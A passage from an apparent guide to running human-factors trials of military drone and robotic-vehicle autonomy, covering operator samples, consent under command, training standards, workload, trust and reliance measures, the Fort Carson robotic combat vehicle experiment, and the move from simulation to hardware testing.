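Students differ from military operators in their duties and knowledge as well as their skill. According to *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Predator or Reaper pilot also talks to air traffic control, files flight plans and has to know the rules of war and the weapons on board. An experiment with students leaves out nearly all of this. It can still show whether watching two camera feeds is harder than watching one, but it probably underestimates how busy a real pilot would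 be with two aircraft.

Specialists know the whole job, but they are scarce and often resemble one another. *Effect of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mission Difficulty Level* tested 14 male drone pilots chosen for their similar experience, most of whom flew the same type of drone. Such a group gives consistent measurements, but the results may not hold for pilots with different backgrounds.

A new kind of system may have no specialists to recruit. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data* tested people supervising a simulated drone swarm, a job nobody yet did for a living. The participants were 22 young men from the same science course, all with good experience of video games. The paper argues that such people could become the future operators, but that is a guess about recruiting policy, and a force that gave swarms to its infantry sergeants might get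 different results.

In one live trial, the developers commanded the swarm themselves. A good run by people who already know the software's quirks shows that the system can work, but gives little idea of how long anyone else would need to learn it.

### Gamers and pilots

In September 2008 the US Air Force was short of drone pilots. Its chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, ordered 100 newly trained pilots a year to fly drones instead of crewed aircraft, and set up a test of whether people without pilot training could learn the job. Meanwhile, researchers were asking whether keen video-game players could do it.

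*Operator Selection for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (McKinley, McIntire and Funke, 2011) compared 30 volunteers in three groups: pilots, experienced gamers and people who were neither. Gamers were best at finding, identifying and tracking targets, and pilots were best at handling several tasks at once. Pilots and gamers landed a simulated drone about equally well, and both did better than the third group. With around ten people per group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, so pilots and gamers may still differ in landing skill.

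In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) had 60 gamers, private pilots and professional pilots make 21 decisions, at three levels of danger, during a simulated civilian cargo flight. Professional pilots and gamers were the most confident, and gamers were less overconfident overall, according to Medical Xpress (2017). All three groups were more confident in decisions controlled by the drone's system than in those where the operator stepped in. This agreement makes it less likely that the difference in confidence comes from one kind of background, although a civilian cargo flight is very different from a search for enemy trucks.

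An experiment is more useful for autonomy trials if it varies both the level of autonomy and the kind of operator. Williams (2012), in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience*, did this for the US Federal Aviation Administration with 16 pilots and 16 people who had never flown. Each took a simulated drone along a route of about 60 miles, which the drone followed by itself in the automated condition. In the manual condition, the participant entered each new heading and altitude with on-screen buttons.

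In the manual condition, pilots stayed closer to the route than non-pilots, several of whom let the drone drift and never corrected its heading. On the first leg, the automation was more accurate overall than manual control. On the second, pilots flying manually were more accurate than the automation, which followed a simple rule of starting each turn 0.8 miles before the waypoint. Automation would therefore have looked better on both legs if Williams had tested only non-pilots, but worse on the second leg if he had tested only pilots.

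The effect of the level of autonomy therefore depended on the kind of operator, and a trial with novices may overstate how much automation helps a trained crew. The evidence is modest, since each combination had eight people and the interaction on the second leg had a p-value of 0.036. Williams could not tell whether flight training caused the difference or whether people who become pilots already differ from others. The pilots were also older on average, and 12 of the 16 were men, compared with 7 of the 16 non-pilots.

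Matching can remove some of these differences. In *Navigation Experience and Mental Representations of the Environment*, researchers paired each of 18 student pilots with a non-pilot of the same sex who played video games about as often. They had to test 49 non-pilots to find 18 matches. Matching still leaves differences that nobody measured, such as motivation.

### Students and soldiers on the same task

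Giving the same autonomy task to students and then to soldiers would be even more useful, but such comparisons are hard to find. Barber, Abich and colleagues (2018) came close to making one in *Soldier–Robot Team Communication*. They tested 29 officer candidates at Fort Benning, who watched a simulated street for threats and could ask a robot on another street for reports. The researchers set the difficulty by varying how fast people appeared on the street (15, 30 or 60 a minute), and they based these levels on earlier work with undergraduates.

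The levels did not work as planned, as the soldiers' workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three rates and averaged below 30 out of 100 at each. Accuracy was 91% at the slowest rate, 97% at the middle one and 88% at the fastest, and only the drop from the middle rate to the fastest was significant. The experiment had no student group, so it is impossible to know whether soldiers find the task easier than students do or whether something else had changed since the earlier work. Barber and colleagues advise testing any difficulty setting on people from the target population before the main trial.

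Soldiers with more gaming experience also rated all four of the robot's display designs as easier to use, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.49. A sample of keen gamers would probably rate a new display better than the average platoon would.

### Training to a standard

Laboratory training is often short. Barber and colleagues trained up to 15 soldiers at once using 30 minutes of narrated slides, with about a minute of practice on each main task. Shephard Media's *First group of UPT pilots graduate from Predator training* describes an initial Predator course with 84 hours of classes, 16 in the simulator and 8 in flight. A trial of one screen does not need a course like that, but operators are still learning the controls after a minute of practice.

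The team can give all operators the same training time or train them all to the same standard. Equal time suits a force that can spare only one day for training and wants the level of autonomy that works best after that day. Training to a common standard makes more sense if the force will use the system for years and cares little about performance in the first week. The time each operator takes to reach the standard is then also a result, because a rule that people learn in two hours is easier to field than one that takes them two days.

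In *Scaling Robotic Displays*, the soldiers practised driving the robot in the field with both displays, then had to show the trainer that they could perform a series of manoeuvres. They also learned the features of the course beforehand, so discovering them would not affect the timed runs.

The team should write down the standard before training starts and can base it on scores from a few experienced operators. For the road search, the standard might be finding eight of ten trucks on a practice road. A single pass is weak evidence of skill. An operator who finds 60% of trucks on average has about a 17% chance of finding at least eight on any one road, and a 67% chance of doing so at least once in six roads. Requiring two passes in a row reduces his chance within six roads to 12%. An operator who finds 90% on average will almost certainly pass within six roads under either rule. These figures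 assume that nobody improves between roads.

The standard should also cover the skills that the autonomy rule depends on. Under the veto rule, for example, it could require each operator to cancel a wrong circle before the countdown ends. A similar check might have helped Williams, whose participants flew one short practice route. If he had first made each of them bring a drifting drone back on course, he would have known whether the non-pilots who let their drones drift lacked the skill or did not think a correction was necessary.

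Dropping operators who don't reach the standard in the time available can bias the comparison, just as dropping those who ignore the veto button can. If a quarter of the manual group fails but nobody in the veto group does, the manual group keeps only its better operators and looks stronger than it is. The team should report how many operators failed in each group, and should also show the results with every trained operator included. Dropping people with unusual scores can cause the same problem. *Scaling Robotic Displays* left out one soldier who was an extreme outlier on every measure, but a force that bought the robot would have some soldiers like that.

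### Comparing an old method with a new one

Operators usually arrive with experience of the old method and none of the new one. Suppose a battalion's operators have used the approval rule for a year and find 85% of trucks with it. With the veto rule they find 75% on their first run and gain two points per run until they level off at 91%. In a trial with four runs under each rule, they would average 78% with the veto rule, which would make it look 7 points worse, although by the ninth run it would be 6 points better.

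Counterbalancing the order of the rules does not remove the advantage of a familiar rule, because the operators gained their experience with it before the trial. The best check is to plot each rule's scores run by run. If the scores under the new rule are still rising at the end, the operators were still learning it when the trial ended. The team can then extend the practice or, if there is no time, report the last few runs separately.

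Another option is to recruit people who are new to both methods, but this changes what the trial measures. Novices have nothing to unlearn, while an operator who has used the approval method for a year may expect the drone to wait and so let the countdown run out. If the battalion will retrain its current operators, that habit is one of the drawbacks of switching, and the trial should measure its effect.

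Unequal training can also favour the new system. The contractor may send its best instructor to teach it, while operators get only a ten-minute refresher on the old one. The comparison is fairer if operators have the same instructor and equal practice time for both.

### Consent under command

Research ethics requires that participants be free to refuse, but it is hard for a soldier to refuse the officer who writes his annual report. Pressure also damages the data, because a soldier who did not want to come may click through the task without paying attention, and one who wants to please his commander may praise whatever the commander seems to favour.

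US Department of Defense Instruction 3216.02 forbids superiors from influencing their subordinates' decisions about taking part in research. Officers and senior non-commissioned officers may not be present when researchers recruit soldiers in their chain of command or obtain those soldiers' consent, but they can attend a separate session if they want to volunteer. If the research carries more than minimal risk and recruitment takes place in a group, an ombudsman independent of the study must attend.

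Other countries also review such research. The Bioethics Committee at the Military Medical Chamber in Warsaw approved the study of 14 drone pilots before it began. But a committee does not hear what a company commander tells his soldiers the evening before, so the study plan should state who will ask them to take part.

Researchers can speak to the soldiers without their commander present and ask each one in private whether he or she wants to take part. The commander should not learn who refused, and those who refuse should not get a worse job for the day. Individual scores should also stay with the researchers, because a qualified pilot who suspects that a bad run could affect his flying career has good reason to stay away. That would leave the trial with the more confident pilots.

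### Whoever the unit can spare

A unit asked to provide twelve soldiers will usually send those it can most easily spare, who may be new arrivals or people on light duties. If a general is coming to watch, it may instead send the best operators in the battalion. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison between conditions for the people who came, but their average score may be a poor guide to how the rest of the unit would perform.

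The researchers can ask for a list of eligible soldiers, draw names at random and invite those people to volunteer. If the unit refuses, they should at least record each participant's trade, rank and experience, and compare these with the figures for the whole unit.

A mixed group can also reveal problems that a more selective sample would miss. The officer candidates in *Scaling Robotic Displays* included former infantrymen, engineers, intelligence analysts and equipment repairers, as well as people just out of basic training. Fourteen of the 36 wore prescription lenses, and those with glasses had to take them off to use the helmet-mounted display.

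If several units take part, each should provide operators for every condition, or differences in training between the units will look like an effect of the condition. With two conditions and 12 soldiers from each of two companies, the team can assign six soldiers from each company to each condition.

### Crews

When a system needs a crew, all its members have to work under the same rule, so a trial has to assign whole crews to conditions, and each crew gives only one score. The Predator class that Shephard Media describes had 20 students in ten crews, each with a pilot and a sensor operator. A trial in which each of the ten crews tried both rules would reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

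Individual ratings do not solve this problem. Suppose both members of each of 12 crews rate their workload, and the ratings within a crew have a correlation of 0.5. For comparing one set of crews with another, the 24 ratings carry about as much information as 24/(1 + 0.5), or 16, independent ratings. The second rating from each crew adds less as the correlation rises.

Crews of specialists are even harder to find than individual specialists. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment on eight military drone operators with four to eight years of experience. The experiment compared a team of three flying three drones with one operator flying all three using a software toolkit.

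| | Team of three | One operator with the toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicles leaving | 1% | 3% |
| Missed vehicles arriving | 1% | 3% |
| Reported the same vehicle more than once | 25% | 8% |
| Time for the mission to stabilise | 13 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

The team missed fewer vehicles, but it repeated itself more and took longer to settle down. Eight people can form only two teams of three with no shared members, so the experiment is good evidence about these operators but weak evidence about teams in general. The toolkit changed along with the number of people, so it may explain part of the difference.

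A trial team also has to decide whether to use existing crews or form new ones. Two people who have flown together for a year divide the work without discussing it, whereas strangers have to agree on who watches which screen. A one-operator system might therefore look better when compared with newly formed crews than with the crews a force actually has. If the trial uses existing crews, it is safer to keep a complete spare crew in reserve, because replacing one sick member with a stand-in would create a new crew.

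## Measuring performance, workload and trust

One run of the road search can produce dozens of measurements, including the operator's heart rate and the seconds he takes to report a truck. Teams usually choose the measures of mission performance first, because the commander's decision depends on them. Measures of workload, situation awareness, trust and reliance help to explain the results, and may show that an operator who did well today would struggle on a harder road.

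### Mission performance

Detection counts mean little without false alarm counts, because an operator can find every truck by reporting every shape. Suppose a road holds 20 trucks and 20 decoys, such as farm trailers under tarpaulins. If an operator reports 18 trucks and 4 decoys with the veto rule, and 16 trucks and 2 decoys with the approval rule, the veto rule produces more detections but also more false alarms.

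Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell trucks from decoys from the willingness to report. The measure of ability is d′ = z(share of trucks reported) − z(share of decoys reported), where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Here d′ is 2.12 under both veto (1.28 + 0.84) and approval (0.84 + 1.28). The veto rule has made the operator more willing to report but no better at recognising trucks, and the commander could probably get the same result by telling operators to report when in doubt. On a real road nobody can count every rock that might pass for a truck, so field teams usually give false alarms per hour or per kilometre instead of a percentage.

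Average reporting time can mislead because a missed truck has no reporting time. Suppose operators find all ten trucks under one rule, in an average of 40 seconds, and only the six easiest under the other, in an average of 25 seconds. The second rule looks faster because its average leaves out the four hardest trucks. If each miss counts as the full two minutes that a truck stays in view, the second average rises to 63 seconds. Researchers can also report the share of trucks found within 60 seconds, which combines speed and detection in one number.

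After a machine failure, the team should record whether the operator noticed it, how long he took to notice, and what errors he made in the next few minutes. The errors matter because an operator can notice the failure within ten seconds and still fly the drone off the route.

The team can score most of this from computer logs. Human scorers have to judge the rest, such as whether an operator's report was clear enough to act on, and they should not know which rule the operator was using. A scorer who helped build the veto software may judge its users generously in unclear cases. The team can remove the countdown from the recordings before scoring, although some behaviour will still reveal the rule.

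Two scorers should judge the same sample of runs. If each passes 80% of the reports at random, they will agree on about 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If the scorers agree on 86% of the reports, kappa is 18 points divided by 32, or 0.56. This is only moderate agreement, and a team that gets it should rewrite the scoring rules before the trial.

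### Workload

#### The NASA Task Load Index

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a run, the operator rates six sources of workload from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of sources, the operator then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. Each source's weight in the overall score is the number of times the operator picked it.

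| Demand | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance (0 = perfect, 100 = failure) | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Effort | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | | 15 | 975 |

His weighted score is 975/15 = 65. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives 50 for the same answers. Scores of 55 from one laboratory and 62 from another may therefore differ only because the laboratories calculated them differently, so the score is safest for comparing conditions within one trial.

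NASA-TLX is popular, but it meets only 38% of the reviewers' guideline at the HRI Scale Database, a website where experts check how researchers developed their questionnaires. The rating is based on the steps the developers reported, so it doesn't measure how well the questionnaire works in practice.

A workload score also doesn't show why a task was difficult. *Modified Cooper Harper Scales for Assessing Unmanned Vehicle Displays* (Donmez, Cummings and colleagues) adapts a flowchart that test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. The operator answers up to three yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the mission can be completed safely, and ends at a rating from 1 (excellent) to 10 (critical information missing). Each rating is tied to a particular fault, so a 9 means that the controls are confusing. The researchers' example is a Predator B that crashed in Arizona in 2006, where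 the same lever set the airspeed at the pilot's console and controlled the camera at the other console. Of the 60 students who tried the flowchart, 86% thought it helped them find faults in a display, and 32% said they could not have found them without it. These are opinions, and the experiment would have been stronger if it had tested whether people could find known faults in a display.

#### Secondary tasks and probes

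A secondary task measures how much attention an operator has to spare. The team tells him to put the truck search first and, when he can, to press a button on hearing his call sign. If he misses 4% of the calls when he has nothing else to do, 10% with one drone and 28% with two, the second drone is using up attention even if he still finds every truck. This works only if he does put the search first, so the team has to check both scores. Radio traffic that is already part of the job makes a good secondary task, because operators don't see it as an experimenter's trick.

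Short probes measure changes in workload during a run. A questionnaire given after 20 minutes produces one number for the whole period, even if the operator was idle for 15 minutes and overwhelmed for 5. In a probe, a tone sounds every two minutes and the operator presses a key from 1 to 5 to rate his workload at that moment. Overloaded operators tend to ignore the tone, so leaving out unanswered probes makes the busiest condition look easier than it was. The team should report how many probes went unanswered in each condition.

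#### Body sensors

Body sensors can record continuously without interrupting the operator. Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, usually falls when people concentrate hard, and pupils widen. But pupils also widen in dim light, and heat, coffee and walking in body armour all affect the heart. A seated operator in a steadily lit simulator therefore gives much cleaner data than a soldier outdoors, where sensors may also fail, as some did in the live swarm trial with two commanders. Every sensor needs a resting baseline for each operator, because people's normal readings differ widely. Sensor data are best used to support ratings and secondary tasks, and choosing an autonomy rule on heart data alone would be risky.

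### Situation awareness

The best-known measure of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. The simulation stops at a moment the operator cannot predict, the screens go blank, and he answers questions about what was happening. In the road search, he might have to mark both drones on a map, say which shapes nobody has checked yet, and predict which drone will have to turn back first. These questions test what he has seen, what he understands and what he expects to happen. His answers are checked against the simulation's data, so the score does not depend on how he rates his own awareness.

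One freeze yields only a few answers. If an operator answers six questions at each of three freezes and knows the answer to three in four, his score will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The method also tests memory. An operator who knows where to find a drone's battery level on the screen may not bother to remember it, and he will score badly even though he could have looked it up in a second.

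Experimenters cannot freeze a live trial to question the operator. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, the convoy keeps moving, and blanking the operator's screen could cause a crash. Even if a safety pilot takes over, the situation will have changed by the time the screen comes back, so the interruption spoils the rest of the run. The experimenter also may not know the right answers, such as where a civilian car has gone.

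One alternative is to ask the operator a question over the radio while the screens stay on, and to time the answer. A slow answer suggests that he had to search for the information, but it may only mean that he was busy, so this measure mixes awareness with workload. Another is to plant an event, such as a blocked bridge, and record whether he acts on it. A third is to have operators rate their own awareness afterwards, but an operator who never noticed a truck will not lower his rating for missing it.

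### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. The first five statements, such as "The system is deceptive", express distrust. The developers reversed the scores on those five, so that a 7 became a 1, and then added up all 12 scores.

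That total is meaningful only if distrust is simply the opposite of trust, and later studies suggest that it is not. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, combined six US Army Research Laboratory studies in which people worked with software to find targets from a simulated vehicle. The statements fell into two related groups, one for trust and one for distrust, both across all 503 questionnaires and in a set with one from each of 91 people. Spain and colleagues had found the same two groups in an earlier study of 60 students, and Opwis, Wintersberger and Brühlmann found them in an online experiment with 1,485 people.

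The total can therefore hide an important difference between operators. An operator who gives every trust statement a 6 and every distrust statement a 5 gets 57 out of 84. Another who gives every trust statement a 4, four of the distrust statements a 2 and the fifth a 3 also gets 57. The first thinks the drone works well but is wary of it, while the second has no strong feelings. Reporting a separate average for each group of statements would show this difference and requires no extra data.

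There are also doubts about how the scale was developed. The HRI Scale Database's review *Trust in Automation* (2025) points out that the developers tested single words but published full statements, without explaining how they got from one to the other. The best recent support comes from *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports two online studies of 270 Americans each. Participants read about a system, such as a self-driving car or an airline booking app, that either worked well and honestly or did not. Trust scores were 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher for the better versions, and they strongly predicted whether people said they would follow the system's advice. But participants were imagining a system they had never used, and the same questionnaire measured both their trust and their intentions. The paper also provides a three-statement version of the scale,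 which is more practical if operators have to rate their trust after every run.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supports the Pentagon's testing office, wrote a shorter scale for military use, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Four of its nine statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated it in 2020 on one sample of people with military ties and another of civilians. In both samples, the statements separated into understanding and performance, and the scores predicted answers to related questions. A low score on understanding suggests that operators need more training, while a low score on performance suggests that the software needs fixing. Operators who feel that they understand the drone may still be wrong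 about it, so the team should test their knowledge separately.

Few of these samples resemble the soldiers who will use the systems. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, argue that existing scales are based mainly on civilians and young personnel with little operational experience, and leave out questions that weapons raise. They collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a table-top wargame to live firing, and wrote new questions, some of which compared the machine with a "battle buddy". In their analysis, the questions split into four groups, one of which made little sense, and they concluded that their questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust". They blame some confusing questions that asked about two things at once. A military team is probably better off using an established scale and adding a few questions of its own, reported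 separately.

### Reliance

A trust rating is often a poor guide to what operators do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 active-duty military aviators do four simulated flying tasks at once, with automation available for each. The automation was right 70% or 90% of the time. Aviators who used it more performed better, but neither their general attitude to technology nor their scores on the Jian trust scale predicted how much they used it. The kind of task mattered more, and aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the automation on when their workload was high. The study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use, because a sample of 17 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.6 or stronger.

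*Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) tested TOAST in a similar way in a larger experiment. Online workers sorted live bullets from empty casings, by hand or with a software helper that was right 90% or 60% of the time. After the first phase, TOAST scores had fallen among people with the 60% helper and held steady among the others, so the scale was sensitive to poor performance. In the second phase, participants chose between the helper and manual sorting for batches of four items, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each error. The rate at which each person moved towards manual sorting as the penalty rose was not correlated with their TOAST score (r = −0.03, with 294 people).

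That sample is large enough to rule out all but a weak link with this measure. But the measure reflects how much people change their behavior as the penalty rises, so someone who sorted everything by hand at every penalty would have the same flat slope as someone who never did. The result still doesn't support Porter and Fealing's recommendation, made a few months earlier, to use TOAST to predict which operators would misuse or neglect complex systems.

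#### Following right and wrong advice

The direct way to measure reliance is to count how often operators follow the machine when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. Suppose software labels 100 shapes as truck or not truck and gets 80 right, and two groups of operators accept or reject each label. Both groups could average 4.9 out of 7 on the Jian trust scale and still differ in how often they accepted the 20 wrong labels.

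| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Right labels accepted, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong labels accepted, of 20 | 5 (25%) | 10 (50%) |
| Agreement with the software overall | 77% | 86% |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 87 | 86 |

Group B follows wrong advice twice as often, but this does not show up in the trust ratings or the number of correct decisions. Overall agreement differs, but that could be because Group B accepts more correct labels or more incorrect ones.

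The difference matters when the software's accuracy changes. If the operators keep the same habits and the software gets only 60 labels in 100 right, Group A will make 84 correct decisions and Group B 77. If it gets 95 right, Group A will make 89 and Group B 93, both fewer than the software would alone. The groups do equally well when the software is right about 83% of the time. A force that expects its truck detector to get worse in a new country should prefer whatever training or display Group A had.

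Operators can agree with the software without relying on it, because an operator who recognises the truck himself would have given the same answer without it. To separate agreement from reliance, the team can have operators label each shape before they see the software's label, or run a condition without software. If unaided operators make the same mistake on 15% of the shapes that the software gets wrong, the advice accounts for about 10 points of Group A's 25% and 35 points of Group B's 50%.

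Under a veto rule, the team needs the log of opened images to tell whether an operator who didn't object agreed with the software or wasn't paying attention. Under any rule, it needs enough wrong advice to measure reliance. An operator who sees four wrong labels can score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Adding errors allows finer scores but makes the software look less reliable than the real one. A short trial also can't show how reliance develops over months with a fielded system.

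### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

In the summer of 2020, a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, used prototype robotic combat vehicles in what the US Army called a Soldier Operational Experiment. According to Roque (2020), soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four armed robots built on the chassis of the M113, an older armoured personnel carrier. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) report the gunnery scores and trust ratings in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. Four soldiers crewed the two control vehicles and eight crewed the robots, with one driver and one gunner per robot. They trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

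The robot crews fired live ammunition under the Army's gunnery standard for crewed vehicles. The second engagement was offensive and the others were defensive. Experienced evaluators recorded each run and scored every engagement out of 100, partly on how fast the crew dealt with the targets. Qualifying required a score of at least 70.

| Engagement | Crew 3 | Crew 4 | Crew 6 | Crew 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
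| First | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Second | 89 | 100 | 85 | 5 |
| Third | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Fourth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Fifth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sixth | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seventh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 689 | 600 | 685 | 299 |

Brewer and colleagues give Crew 3's total as 684, but its scores add up to 689, which also fits the average they report for the four crews. They mention ten engagements in the text but list seven in the table. Of the 28 scores, 23 qualified. Crew 7, the least experienced, had four of the five failing scores and was slow to identify and destroy targets.

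The soldiers' ratings were much less favourable. They rated their trust in the systems that helped them see around the vehicle, such as the 360-degree cameras, and the robot crews also rated the robots. A third questionnaire had 13 questions about operating the vehicles during the gunnery.

| Role | Trust in camera systems (0 to 100) | Robot is trustworthy (1 to 7) | Robot's autonomous capability (1 to 7) | Gunnery questionnaire (1 to 5) |
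|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control vehicle operator | 52.3 | | | 2.15 |
| Control vehicle gunner | 42.9 | | | 2.66 |
| Robot operator | 25.9 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 2.97 |
| Robot gunner | 50.6 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 3.34 |

The camera ratings varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 points for every role. In discussions after the runs, soldiers said they were worried about safety and reliability. The displays had technical faults, and the robots had a speed limit when driving themselves. Gunners rated the robots' self-driving low although they never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners.

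The crews could score well despite low trust in their robots because they chose to do many tasks by hand. They were slow to take up the new technology, even after substantial training. The gunnery scores are therefore mainly evidence that soldiers can fight a robot by remote control, and little evidence of how well its autonomy works. Despite its name, the event did not compare levels of autonomy, or robots with crewed vehicles. The trust ratings are also grouped by role and the scores by crew, so a reader cannot check whether the crews that trusted their robots more shot better. With only four crews, such a pattern would be weak evidence anyway.

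The event did give the Army useful feedback from operators who had spent weeks with the robots. They did not want to let the robots drive, and they could explain why. According to the U.S. Army's *Robotic combat vehicles display next-gen features in live-fire exercises*, a third party would evaluate the crews, the vehicles and the experiment as a whole for the service's senior leaders. A second experiment followed at Fort Hood in 2022. Aliotta (2022) reports in *1-7 Cav support Army senior leaders with robotic vehicles' decision-making* that it was meant to inform decisions about buying the vehicles.

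### How measures fail

#### Scores at the top or bottom of the scale

A ceiling effect occurs when scores cluster near the top of the scale, leaving little room for improvement. At Fort Carson, 20 of the 28 engagement scores were exactly 100. Even with a much better gun sight, Crews 3 and 6 could have raised their totals by only 11 and 15 points out of 700. The raw time to hit each target would probably still have shown a difference, because it isn't capped once performance is good enough.

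Ratings can also cluster at the bottom of the scale. The robot operators' average rating for autonomous capability was 1.43, with a standard deviation of 1.13, which would match six ratings of 1 and one of 4, so a worse robot could hardly have scored lower. Seven ratings would be odd from four operators. Some soldiers may have answered more than once, in which case the sample includes fewer people than the number of ratings suggests.

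Teams usually run a pilot to check that the task is not too easy. If operators find nearly every truck, the team can hide the trucks better or raise the tempo. The pilot should use people like those in the trial. Barber and colleagues' three difficulty levels were set using students, and officer candidates found all three easy.

#### Answers that do not reflect opinions

Soldiers may give high ratings because the developer is standing behind them or because their commander has praised the system. Asking for ratings under both rules does not help if everyone knows which rule the sponsor favours. It is better for someone with no stake in the system to collect the ratings in private and to call the rules A and B. The team can also add an unscored run at the end and let each operator choose which rule to use, since people may politely give a high rating to a rule they would not choose. The bottom-of-the-scale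 ratings at Fort Carson suggest that the soldiers there felt free to criticise.

Some participants answer trust questionnaires without thinking. When Wright and colleagues prepared the Army data for their study of the Jian scale, they deleted questionnaires that had the same answer to all 12 statements, contradictory answers, or a completion time under six seconds. Someone who gives every statement a 7 is rating the system as both deceptive and dependable. The researchers also deleted incomplete forms and those that stand-ins had filled in for missing participants. In total they removed 101 of the 604 questionnaires, and 95 of those came from a single study in which people could face the same 12 statements up to 22 times. Giving the questionnaire less often, or using the three-statement version, would probably have produced better answers.

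#### Many measures and one lucky result

If approval and veto are equally good, a trial with 10 unrelated measures has a 40% chance of showing a significant difference at the 5% level on at least one, and a trial with 20 has a 64% chance. Real measures overlap, which lowers these figures somewhat, but a team that reports only the measures that showed a difference will still mislead its commander fairly often.

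In the Fort Carson study, Brewer and colleagues ran transcripts of four gunnery runs through software that counts words in many categories. Words about perception, such as "look" and "saw", made up 6 to 8% of the speech in most runs but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. The researchers suggest that such words may indicate how well a crew is working, which is sensible because crews that find targets talk about seeing them. But with only four runs, a category unrelated to performance has a one-in-four chance of being lowest in the worst run, so about five of every 20 such categories would show the same pattern by chance. Brewer and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and a fair test would need new crews and a prediction about this one category.

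A team that tests many measures can correct for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of measures, so that each of ten must reach 0.5% instead of 5%. This keeps false positives rare but makes real effects harder to detect. With 34 operators, the chance of detecting a medium effect falls from 80% to just under 50%. Naming one main measure in advance avoids that loss, because the team can test it at 5% and treat the others as supporting evidence.

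The team's plan should define the main measure as well as name it, because "trucks missed" can be calculated in many ways. The team has to decide whether a late report counts, whether a truck hidden by a failed camera counts, and what to do with a run cut short by weather. Two options for each decision give eight versions of the result. A plan for the road search might define the main measure as the share of trucks that an operator reports within 60 seconds of their first appearing on camera, averaged over his completed runs, with every unreported truck counted as a miss. The team should date the plan and give a copy to someone outside the project before the first operator arrives.

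Experimenters also need to define success at that stage. As the Fort Carson event ended, Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the programme, told Roque that it "was 100% successful because we learned". An event judged by that standard succeeds however the robots perform.

If the veto rule does worse on the main measure but causes less frustration, the frustration result is a reason to look at the rule again in the next trial. But whichever main measure the team chose, the commander should hear about a serious safety problem, such as a third of the operators failing to notice that the truck detector has stopped working.

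## Moving from simulation to hardware and live trials

A desktop simulation can show which autonomy rules deserve further testing, but a force that fields one will use it over unreliable radio links, in wind and rain, and above people on the ground. Test teams usually add these real conditions a few at a time, so that if performance drops they have only a few possible causes to check.

| Step | What becomes real | What the experimenter stops controlling | What to settle first |
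|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop simulation | The operator's attention and choices | Very little | The written rules and the main measure |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delay, the real screens and controls, software faults | The exact timing of events | Task difficulty and the training standard |
| Live-virtual | Wind, battery life, sensor noise and dropped links, for some vehicles | What the real vehicles do, and when runs can start | The measured delay, and a safeguard against sending orders to the wrong vehicle |
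| Live | Terrain, weather and danger, for every vehicle | Light, ground, and how many runs the team completes | The running rules, a fixed software version and spare days |

It helps to repeat at least two conditions unchanged at each step. Suppose operators in the desktop simulation find 6 percentage points more of the trucks with the veto rule than with approval, but only 1 point more at the real control station. Something about the station may be reducing the veto rule's advantage, and the team can look for it before booking a range. With a dozen operators the change could also be chance, so the logs are the place to start.

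Teams can also return to simulation after testing real equipment. If the radio fails for eight seconds twice an hour, they can add those failures to the desktop simulation and test many more operators there than they could in the field.

### Hardware-in-the-loop trials

Delay is often the most important thing that real equipment adds to a simulated road search. Suppose the drone's image takes 1.5 seconds to reach the operator and his cancel command takes 1 second to get back. If the ten-second veto countdown runs on the drone, he has only 7.5 seconds to respond. Busy participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' simulation took nearly six seconds on average, so many responses would probably come too late.

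The team can measure the delay by filming the operator's hand and the simulated drone in the same shot. It can then record a few hours of dropouts on the real radio and play the same recording back in every condition, because random dropouts might occur mostly under one rule. It is also worth cutting the link on purpose to check that the countdown stops as the written rules require.

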